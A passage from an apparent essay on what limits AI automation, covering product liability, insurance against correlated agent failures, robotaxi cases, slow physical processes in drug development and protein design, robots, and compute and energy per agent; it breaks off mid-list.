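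National parliaments must turn the directive into law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* counted three countries that had finished by summer 2026 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Austria published its draft only in late October, and no bill had reached its parliament after the consultation closed on November 12.

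A second European law, the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022, would have helped people who had to prove that somebody was careless. Courts could have ordered AI providers to hand over evidence and, in some circumstances, presumed that the provider's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, and withdrew it (*Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). Each country's own law therefore still governs these claims.

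### A price or a prohibition

Liability puts a price on errors, while licensing rules forbid some work unless a qualified person does or approves it. If an insurer expects an agent's errors to cost $10 per claim, it can budget $10 per claim and use the agent. But no payment would make it legal for an agent to act as someone's lawyer in court or, in Washington State, to deny prior authorization for medical care.

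As AI agents make fewer errors, expected liability falls even if the law doesn't change. But a licensing rule stays the same until a legislature or regulator relaxes it, as Utah has begun to do for acne prescriptions.

Law firms face limits on both what an AI agent is allowed to do and how much of its work they can use. An agent can write an entire brief, but a licensed lawyer has to sign it, and judges punish lawyers who sign without reading. This duty to read limits how many briefs a firm can file, because each lawyer can read only so many in a week.

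There are good reasons to have both liability and regulation. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works poorly when a company could not afford to pay for the harm it might cause, or when its victims would probably never sue. In those cases, the threat of a lawsuit gives the company too little reason to be careful, so the law has to require precautions in advance.

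### What counts as careless

A well-known test of carelessness comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. The judge, Learned Hand, had to decide whether its owner should have kept somebody on board. He wrote that a precaution is a duty when:

B < P × L

B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution. P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. This is the same as the rule for when to check an agent's work, except that Hand assumed the precaution would always prevent the accident.

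In the earlier example, a $50 check catches 80% of errors, each of which costs $10,000. The check is worth its cost at a 1% error rate, so skipping it is careless. At 0.1% it isn't, so a careful company would skip it and, under a negligence rule, would owe nothing for the errors that followed. Under strict liability, which applies even to careful companies, it would pay for all of them. The table shows the average cost per claim.

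| Error rate | Is the check worth making? | Firm's cost under negligence | Customers' cost under negligence | Firm's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Yes | $50 | $20 | $70 |
| 0.1% | No | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| 0.001% | No | $0 | $0.10 | $0.10 |

In this example, the firm makes the same checks under either rule, and the rules differ only in who pays for the remaining errors. Under both, costs fall quickly as agents improve. If agents make one-thousandth as many errors, a firm under strict liability pays ten cents per claim instead of $70.

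Courts seldom have such exact figures, and a jury that sees one badly harmed customer may not care that the average loss was small. A company might therefore keep paying for checks that Hand's test wouldn't require.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters more when a company can copy an AI agent cheaply. Shavell pointed out in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) that a careful company under a negligence rule has no reason to limit how much of a risky activity it does, because other people bear the remaining harm. If an agent leaves customers with $10 of losses per claim, a thousand copies handling a million claims a day leave them with $10 million of losses a day. Under strict liability, the company would bear these losses, so it would have to consider whether each extra claim was worth the risk.

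### Firms that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. It is judgment-proof if it could not pay what a court might order. Shavell explored the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets runs agents that have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the start-up can lose only its $1 million, so its expected loss is $1,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50,000 a year would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the start-up far more than it saved.

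AI agents could make this problem more common. In the past, a company that made a million decisions a day needed thousands of employees and usually had enough assets to be worth suing. Now ten people can run thousands of agents on rented computers.

One remedy is to sue a party with more money, such as the agents' developer, though contracts and negligence rules often make this difficult. Another is to require companies to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance before they operate. Insurance works best if the insurer can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. Otherwise, a company with full cover has even less reason to buy the $50,000 safeguard. The European directive lets governments set up schemes to compensate people hurt by defective products when the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money.

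### A million decisions a day

Suppose a company's agents make a million decisions a day and get one in 100,000 wrong, and each error costs $10,000. The company can expect ten errors a day, costing $100,000, or ten cents per decision. But even a rich company may be unable to pay if all its agents fail together.

If the errors are independent, daily losses stay fairly close to that figure and exceed $200,000 on only about one day in 600. The company can add ten cents to its price and pay for the errors as they occur.

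Now suppose the agents are copies that all succeed or all fail together, and that they fail on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. The average loss is still $100,000 a day, but each failure costs $10 billion.

Preparing for that day is expensive, even though it will probably never come. If the company kept $10 billion in reserve at an annual cost of 5%, it would spend $500 million a year, or about $1.37 per decision, which is nearly 14 times the expected loss.

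Companies normally buy insurance instead of holding such reserves. An insurer with 100 clients like this one could cover their losses if the clients used different models that failed on different days. If they all used the same model, the insurer could lose $1 trillion in a single day, which is close to the combined capital of American property and casualty insurers.

Real failures fall between these extremes. A faulty update might make agents misread one clause that affects 1% of claims, which would cost $100 million on the first day. Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance analytics company Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of this.

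A shared error is also easier to notice than scattered ones, and a company can limit the damage by stopping its agents. At a million decisions a day, the agents make about 694 a minute, so if the company discovers the fault and stops them after ten minutes, the loss is about $69 million instead of $10 billion. It could also try each update on 1% of its agents first. People working from the same bad instructions make correlated errors too, but more slowly, which gives someone more time to notice.

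### What insurers will cover

Most companies are insured against ordinary mistakes, and many of those policies don't mention AI. Insurers could therefore have to pay for risks they never priced. In a report that Goryachev summarises, Gallagher Re warns that old policies were not designed for invented answers, bad automated decisions or models that get worse over time.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions. From January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, gave insurers optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A company whose policy has an exclusion is still liable but has to pay out of its own money, which a large bank can do more easily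 than a start-up.

Correlated failure seems to be a large part of insurers' worry. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could handle a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused losses at 1,000 or 10,000 companies at once.

Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover in 2025 that can pay out when a system performs much worse than it did in the insurer's initial tests. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits agents against its own safety standard and offers cover of up to $50 million. These policies give companies a reason to test their agents.

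But $50 million is only 0.5% of the $10 billion bad day. Insurers also have few past claims to learn from, and an agent's error rate can change with every new model. Understandably, they became more cautious again this summer after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Governments have helped to insure very large risks before. Each American nuclear plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the plants contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that amount. A similar fund could cover correlated AI failures, but its members would have to agree on what counts as one accident. The fund would also be less useful if its members all relied on the same few models, since they might all need money at the same time.

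### Driverless cars as a test

Driverless cars are the clearest test so far of whether a company can take on the liability and remove the human. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. It both develops the driving system and runs the service, so an injured person knows whom to sue. California also requires companies to show they can pay $5 million in damages before they put autonomous cars on public roads, which reduces the judgment-proof problem, where a company can't pay the damages it owes.

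Insurance claims are a good measure of whether this works, because they show how often people seek compensation. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of claim | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
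|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% fewer |

Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate, but allowing for chance, the true figure is probably no higher than seven. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re did the study together, and both claims were still open at the time. Waymo's later crash data look similar. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles, with 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than the company would expect from human drivers.

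These figures suggest that ordinary liability is a small part of the cost. If an average injury claim costs $30,000, human drivers cause about three cents of injury claims per mile and Waymo about a quarter of a cent. A safety driver who earns $30 an hour in a car averaging 15 miles an hour costs $2 a mile. By Hand's test, a safety driver would be too expensive even in a robotaxi that crashed as often as people do.

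The average leaves out rare disasters. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system, including $200 million in punitive damages. A verdict that size would cost nearly $10 a mile spread over 25 million miles but only 24 cents a mile over a billion, so a large fleet can absorb it much more easily than a small one.

Losing permission to operate can matter more than liability. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. General Motors could easily have afforded the compensation, but California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because regulators believed the company had withheld information. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars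 because they ran the same software, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

Waymo has not removed people completely either. Its cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff in uncertain situations, and a few people can supervise a large fleet only if the cars don't all need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars reached dark traffic lights at the same time and requested help. The staff could not answer quickly enough, and some cars blocked the streets while they waited.

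### Whether insurance can absorb it

Waymo's experience is good evidence that liability adds to the cost of automation but doesn't prevent it when errors are rare, mostly independent and quick to appear. Errors in many office tasks are like this. An insurer whose AI agent wrongly pays a few food claims hardly needs to think about liability, and competitors with more reliable agents would have even lower costs.

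Uncertainty about who pays for AI errors is a weaker obstacle than it looks, because courts will answer some of the open questions as cases reach them and companies can settle others by contract. In 2023, Microsoft and several other AI developers promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produced. A developer could make a similar promise about an agent's mistakes and charge for it. Catalini, one of the economists behind the measurability gap, calls roughly this arrangement "liability as a service" in Murray's article. Small businesses would benefit most, because they have the least power to negotiate a vendor's standard terms.

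Correlated failure is the best argument that liability will remain a limit. Better agents fail less often, but widespread use of the same few models makes each failure larger, and an insurer has to be able to pay for the worst day as well as the average one. The insurer can limit how many decisions are at risk before anyone can stop the agents. A $50 million policy covers 5,000 errors at $10,000 each. An office making a million decisions a day could make that many errors in about seven minutes. That may be long enough to catch a fault that sends payments to the wrong bank account, but it is too short to catch an agent approving bad roof repairs, because the roofs might not leak for five years.

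## Physical time, equipment and energy

A sensor might reveal a bad roof repair years before it leaks, but somebody would have to build the sensor and install it on the roof. Better AI would help with some physical delays like this more than others, depending on what causes them.

### What better AI could change

AI automation is limited by the laws of physics and by how long some processes take. Cells divide only so fast, a container ship needs two or three weeks to cross the Pacific, and engineers usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days. Other work needs a machine that can handle objects, such as a robot that replasters a damp wall. Agents and robots both depend on things that people have to build or mine, including chips, power stations and copper.

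| Constraint | Example | What better AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Processes that take their own time | Cell growth, clinical follow-up, drying plaster | Shorten some of them, by finding a faster process or an earlier test |
| Machines that handle objects | A robot that can replaster a wall | Remove most of the shortage, as fast as factories can build the machines |
| Inputs that people build or mine | Chips, electricity, copper | Reduce the amount needed and speed up construction |
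| Physical law | The speed of light, the minimum energy of computing | Nothing |

Physical law sets the firmest of these limits, but for now it matters least. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per arithmetic operation, over 200 million times as much. An operation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but engineers will run into many other problems before they reach Landauer's limit.

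### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from a little more of one input its marginal returns. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little by hiring more pilots. He suggests applying the idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon.

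He lists five things that limit the returns to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and physical law. Particle physicists, for instance, have many clever theories but too little data to choose between them. Much greater intelligence might not help them without a bigger accelerator.

Amodei also says that a very intelligent AI system has to wait for experiments in the short run, but may later invent ways to avoid the wait, such as replacing a test on live animals with one on cells. He expects intelligence to get around most obstacles eventually, so the important question is how long that will take.

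### One drug from idea to pharmacy

Drug development has good records of how long each stage takes. *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, gives widely used estimates in which a typical drug takes 13.5 years to develop.

The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the time still needed to develop a pill for a chronic illness if all thinking and paperwork took no time. It assumes that chemists need twelve monthly rounds of making and testing compounds, and that recruiting patients takes a year for each of the two larger trials.

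| Stage | Typical time | Time left | What fills the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a compound | 4.5 years | 1 year | Making compounds and testing them on cells |
| Preclinical work | 1 year | 0.5 years | Dosing animals, manufacturing the drug |
| Phase I, for safety | 1.5 years | 0.5 years | Giving volunteers increasing doses |
| Phase II, for signs of benefit | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | A year of recruitment, six months of treatment |
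| Phase III, for proof | 2.5 years | 2 years | A year of recruitment, a year of treatment |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 years | none | |
| Total | 13.5 years | 5.5 years | |

The year of treatment in Phase III comes from international guidelines, which normally expect at least 100 patients to have taken a long-term drug for a year before approval.

By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast thinking would make this drug's development about 2.5 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the thinking and paperwork saves four years, the next doubling saves two, and the one after that saves one. Development then takes 6.5 years, only a year more than the minimum, so the marginal return to intelligence is small.

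Recruitment takes two of the remaining 5.5 years, and agents could help by searching medical records for suitable patients. If every patient enrolled on the first day, 3.5 years would be left.

Design can be a small part of the time it takes to develop a vaccine. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine in two days in January 2020, the first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised it in December. Amodei argues that vaccines like it should have taken about two months instead of nine to get through trials and approval. But Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart, and regulators wanted half the volunteers to have at least two months of follow-up after the second, which adds up to about three months. Amodei may still be right that the world should have accepted more risk while thousands of people were dying every day, but a better vaccine design would not have settled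 how much risk to accept.

Better thinking can help more by preventing failures. Only about 12% of drugs that enter Phase I reach patients, based on multiplying the success rates that Paul and colleagues give for each stage. Most of the losses come in Phase II, where 34% succeed. If AI doubled that rate, companies would need to test only half as many drugs in people for each one approved. Each drug would still take as long to test, but doctors and patients would have more time for trials of the good ones.

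AI-discovered drugs have had mixed results in clinical trials so far. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80–90% of them passed Phase I, well above the usual rate. Only about 40% passed Phase II, close to the industry average, though the sample was small. AI seems to have helped companies make safe molecules before it helped them understand diseases. Today's models are much better than the ones used to discover those drugs, but drugs discovered with them have not had time to finish Phase II.

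### Ways to shorten the rest

A more effective drug needs a smaller trial. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each of two groups is:

patients per group = 16 / d²

Here d is the drug's effect divided by the natural variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while one four times as effective needs only 25. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because they have to evaluate drugs that barely work. If AI designs much better drugs, recruitment could take only weeks. Checking for rare side effects would still require large trials, because ruling out a harm that affects one in a thousand patients takes about 3,000 patients without a single case.

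The other obvious remedy is to run experiments in parallel. Suppose a project needs 1,000 experiments that take two weeks each. Running them one at a time would take 38 years. A laboratory that could run 100 at once would finish in 20 weeks, and one that could run all 1,000 at once would finish in two weeks, provided that no experiment depended on the results of another. If the experiments must be done in ten rounds, each depending on the one before, the project will take at least 20 weeks however large the laboratory is. AI can reduce the number of rounds by choosing experiments better, but the remaining rounds must still run in order.

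This is why Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one. He thinks a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that there could be ten times as many if there were more talented researchers. His best example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Experiments caused only part of that delay, so an AI system that made such connections sooner could save decades. However, Amodei's examples are all discoveries that succeeded, and for each of them researchers also had promising ideas that failed only when tested.

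Automated laboratories can run more experiments at once. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design experiments for a robotic laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins. The laboratory ran thousands of tests side by side, but in six successive rounds, because each round's design depended on the previous round's results. The work also suited automation because robots could pipette the mixtures into plates.

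Many experiments are hard to automate. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes James Zou, a Stanford biomedical data scientist who has built virtual laboratories run by AI. Zou says that real automated laboratories mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, that animal experiments are much harder to automate, and that the existing laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

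Simulation could replace laboratory work, and in some fields it already does. Car companies simulate thousands of crashes for each car they wreck. But a simulation is reliable only where somebody has checked it against real measurements, and biology has few good ones. OpenAI, describing its work on proteins with the company Retro Biosciences, called computer-only tests of protein models "often of limited value" because better scores may not mean more useful proteins.

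Doctors can also look for earlier signs of success. In HIV trials they measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting to see who gets ill, and this has saved years. But a treatment can improve the early sign without helping the patient. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable assumption that this would prevent sudden deaths. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. AI could search huge sets of medical records for better early signs, but someone has to follow patients until the real result is known, at least once, to confirm that a sign can be trusted.

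### Protein designs that still need a laboratory

In November 2026, OpenAI tested whether a general-purpose model could design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common first step towards a drug. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports signs of binding for all five targets. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. The laboratory tested 322 designs, of which 35 (10.9%) bound.

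That is lower than the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, though the targets were different. On a computer-only test, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2, the model whose designs went to the laboratory, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Nobody can tell how much the internal model's higher score means in practice until a laboratory makes its proteins.

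Claude had done better in August. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that the company's models designed proteins for 15 targets and succeeded with 14. *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026) cites totals from the testing company Adaptyv, which show that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound to their targets. The comparison with OpenAI's result is loose, because Claude relied on specialised programs throughout and the targets differed.

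If each design has an independent 10.9% chance of binding, a laboratory has to test 26 to be 95% sure of finding one that binds, compared with ten if the chance is 27%. But it can test 26 designs in parallel as easily as ten, so the better designs save money and equipment but don't produce a result much sooner.

Faster computing would also make laboratory tests a larger share of the cost of protein design. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, puts Anthropic's main run at 12,500 hours of H100 time, plus probably more than $100,000 of laboratory tests. In September, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) valued 2,500 H100 hours at about $10,000, or $4 an hour. At that rate, the run's computing would have cost about $50,000. The same article reports that Claude had since made more than 30 of the programs that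 biologists use about four times faster, on average. If that speedup applied to the whole run, computing would cost about $12,500, and the laboratory tests' share of the total would rise from about two thirds to nearly 90%.

Binding is also only the first test. A protein that binds to its target may still be poisonous or break down in the blood, and finding that out requires the animal and human trials in the drug timetable.

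### More ideas than experiments

Scientists are starting to notice the difference in speed. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports that 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

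The later stages are often physical. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly a quarter of the scientists named experiments or data collection as their main constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Biologists, unlike mathematicians, often have to run an experiment to check an AI system's answer.

AI has so far helped mostly with desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages.

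A laboratory's backlog can grow even while it does more experiments. A laboratory that used to have ten ideas a month and test all ten might now have 30 and test 12. Its backlog grows by 18 a month, but it does two more experiments and can choose the best 12 of the 30 ideas. How much it gains depends on whether it can recognise the best ideas, and Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not examine the quality of the hypotheses. When Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between research proposals, the best model did only slightly better than chance, so having AI sort the backlog may not help much yet.

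The survey has other weaknesses. Hall points out that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. The figures are also the scientists' own impressions, and few people keep count of their untested hypotheses.

### Robots outside demonstrations

Robots could take over some of the laboratory work and much of the plastering. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.7 million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Nearly all of these repeat a few movements in spaces that engineers have arranged for them, which are much more orderly than a damp living room that needs plastering.

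Humanoid robots, which companies are building to work in places designed for people, are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. In one of the longest factory trials, robots from the company Figure loaded metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Over eleven months they worked about 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour. Figure's target was to place more than 99% of parts correctly. At exactly 99%, a robot would misplace a part about every 83 minutes, and someone would have to be nearby to fix it.

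Homes are harder for robots to work in. The company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot in October 2025, and planned for staff to steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. Robots have probably become more reliable since then, because the AI models that control them are improving quickly.

Reliability can affect the cost of a robot's work more than the robot's price does. Suppose a robot costs $50,000, needs $5,000 of maintenance a year, and works 5,000 hours a year for three years. It costs $4.33 an hour. If it works at half a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour costs $8.67. A technician who earns $30 an hour and looks after four robots raises that to $23.67, of which $15 is for the technician. If the robots become so reliable that one technician can look after 40, the cost falls to $10.17. If the robots were free but no more reliable, it would fall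 only to $17.

Even perfect robots would spread more slowly than perfect software agents. A company can copy an agent a million times in an afternoon if it has the chips, but a million robots need millions of motors, gears and batteries, and somebody has to install each machine and repair it when it wears out. Waymo, for example, needs a car for every copy of its driving software. Robots also learn more slowly. An agent can practise with spreadsheets thousands of times a minute, while a robot that practises plastering a real wall has to wait for the plaster to dry. Developers do much of the training on simulated walls, but wet plaster is hard to simulate well.

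### How many agents a megawatt can run

Memory limits how many AI agents can run at once, because each agent needs its own store of the text it is working with. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, needs about 33 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes. The model itself takes up 140, which leaves 500 gigabytes, enough for 15 agents with 100,000 tokens each.

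The server also has to be fast enough. The chips read nearly all of the memory each time they produce the next token for each of the 15 agents, and they can do this about 40 times a second. Each agent could therefore write up to 40 tokens, or about 30 words, a second.

Such a server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or a little over 12 with cooling and other overheads. A megawatt can power about 82 of these servers, or 656 chips.

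| Context per agent | Agents per server | Agents per megawatt | Agents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 152 | about 12,000 | 12 million |
| 100,000 tokens | 15 | about 1,200 | 1.2 million |
| 1 million tokens | 1 | about 80 | 80,000 |

Agents with 100,000 tokens each, running around the clock on a gigawatt of power, would work as many hours as nearly six million full-time employees. This fits Amodei's assumption that the computers used to train a powerful model could later run millions of copies of it.

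The true number could easily be ten times higher or lower. The estimate may be too high because leading models are larger than Llama 3 70B and because it leaves out the time agents spend reading new material. But agents can also share stored text and do not need the chips while they wait for a web page to load, which would raise the number. A newer rack of 72 Nvidia GB200-generation chips has about 13.4 terabytes of memory and draws about 120 kilowatts. By the same method, a megawatt of these racks could run about 2,800 agents, a little over twice the earlier estimate.

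Power limits the number of agents much more than it affects their price. Each agent in the H100 example uses about 800 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs under seven cents an hour, while its share of the chips costs about $2.13 at Anthropic's $4 rate. A company would be willing to pay several times more for electricity to get connected sooner.

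AI companies have been overcoming this limit by spending more on computing. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. At $4 an hour, that would rent 1.1 million H100 chips full-time, enough for about two million agents with 100,000 tokens each if the company used the chips for nothing else. A large customer pays less per hour, but it also needs chips for training and research.

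Spending cannot keep quadrupling for long. Three more years at that rate would raise Anthropic's spending to $2.6 trillion a year, about a twelfth of American GDP. Construction time would probably slow the growth before a lack of money did. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Even in a running factory, making a chip takes around three months. By the end of 2025, GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, had orders stretching into 2029.

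These delays partly depend on how badly people want to avoid them. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 chips in an old Memphis factory in 122 days, partly by bringing in its own gas turbines. But xAI relied on chips and turbines that other companies had already built, and there would not be enough of them if everyone tried this at once.

### Better algorithms for the same chips

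Better algorithms let developers get more from the chips they already have. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some among the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Our World in Data gives Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as 9.4 × 10²⁶, more than nine times that threshold. Outside estimates for Claude were too high, so the one for Astra may be wrong too.

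McCandlish expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow. If so, chips would limit AI much less than you would expect from the number of chip factories. An algorithm that lets the same chips run four times as many agents adds as much capacity as three more data centres of the same size, without any construction.

Researchers need chips to find algorithms, and some algorithms bring large benefits only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that measured how much computing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved compared with an older design. In small training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, the older design needed about six times as much computing to match the transformer. At 10¹⁷ operations it needed 28 times as much, and the experimenters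 extrapolated to 91 times at the scale of the original 2017 transformer. A laboratory that never got more chips would have missed most of the benefit and might not have noticed how good the idea was.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this dependence into a forecast. In their model, investment in computing also drives progress in algorithms, so if computing grows more slowly, agents take longer to become capable of long tasks. But they acknowledge that this assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so the model is not evidence against one. McCandlish's figures suggest that algorithms can improve further without extra training compute than many people thought. They do not show what would happen if the supply of compute stopped growing, because Anthropic's total spending on computing was quadrupling each year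 while it found those algorithms.

### If robots build the robots

A shortage of machines and power stations might not last long if robots could build more of them. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could first direct human workers, raising physical output perhaps tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the physical work and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar think this robot economy could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology, and faster as the technology improved.

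The number of robots could plausibly double in a year. A robot that earns $10 an hour after running costs and works 5,000 hours a year earns $50,000. If a robot also costs $50,000, each one earns enough in a year to buy another, and the number doubles. If better designs and robot labour cut the price to $10,000, doubling takes about ten weeks.

Industry has grown this fast before. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling output each year on average. Manufacturers had car factories to convert and a government that would pay almost anything. An AI company that expected its robots to transform the economy might find investors nearly as willing to spend.

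If annual production doubled each year from 13,000 humanoids in 2025, the total built would reach 100 million in 2037. If production grew tenfold each year, the total would pass 100 million in 2029. A few large factories could achieve the first tenfold increases because humanoid production is starting from so little, though such growth seems absurd for cars.

The calculation assumes that money can always buy the parts. A maker of precision gears can supply 100 robot customers from spare stock, but to supply 100 million it has to build factories, which need machine tools, steel and copper. A new copper mine typically takes more than 15 years from discovery to production. AI could shorten the exploration, financing and permitting that take up much of that time, but miners would still have to move the rock. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate is for an economy that already makes everything it needs,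 so the early doublings could be slower than the later ones.

This argument is a strong reason not to treat shortages of robots, chips or electricity as permanent. If robots can do general physical work by about 2030, as Bayesian Investor expects, those shortages might ease within a decade or two. Robots would do much less to shorten inherently slow processes. Even if they could build the laboratories and make every compound for the chronic-illness pill on the day somebody thought of it, patients would still have to take it for six months in Phase II and a year in Phase III.

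## Whether these limits are really limits of people

Patients would have to take a new pill for a year whether people or robots ran the trial. The other limits that remain once agents are reliable may also come from the work and the institutions around it, rather than from agents lacking an ability that only people have. One way to test this claim is to look at the same work done without AI and see which delays remain.

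### A million contractors

Suppose an insurer replaces its AI agents with a million human contractors. The contractors are honest, competent and as fast as software, but none of them has worked for the company before.

They would not know that the local roofer inflates his invoices. If each of them asked the office's specialist one question that took her two minutes, she would need about 33,000 hours, or nearly 17 working years, to answer them. The insurer would also have to check their work, because it would not know how often they made mistakes. A random sample would reveal the average error rate but not the worst contractors. If one in a hundred, or 10,000 people, got half of their claims wrong and the rest made no errors, the average would be 0.5%, too low for a $50 check on a $10,000 claim to be worth its cost. Customers could still sue the insurer over the claims they got wrong, and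 damp walls would still have to dry.

The contractors would remove some delays, though. In the earlier storm example, ten employees needed 12.5 days to approve 10,000 claims. If the insurer authorised 10,000 contractors to approve one each, they would finish in six minutes. Some of the million contractors would have medical licences, so they could refuse treatments in Washington State, which no number of AI agents could lawfully do.

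Contractors could also check each other's work, and they would be less likely than copies of one AI model to all miss the same error, because they are different people. A million clones of one contractor would share the same blind spots, as copies of a model do.

The comparison changes after a year:

| Limit | Contractors on the first day | The same contractors after a year | Copies of one agent after a year |
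|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Know none of the office's habits | Know most of them | Share each other's notes, but may not have gained an expert's judgement |
| Verification | Have no record at this office | Each have their own record | Share one record, until the model changes |
| Liability | The insurer pays for their errors | The insurer still pays | The insurer still pays, and many errors may come at once |
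| Physical time | Wait for plaster to dry | Still wait | Still wait |

### What the argument proves

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The contractors have every ability that competent people share.
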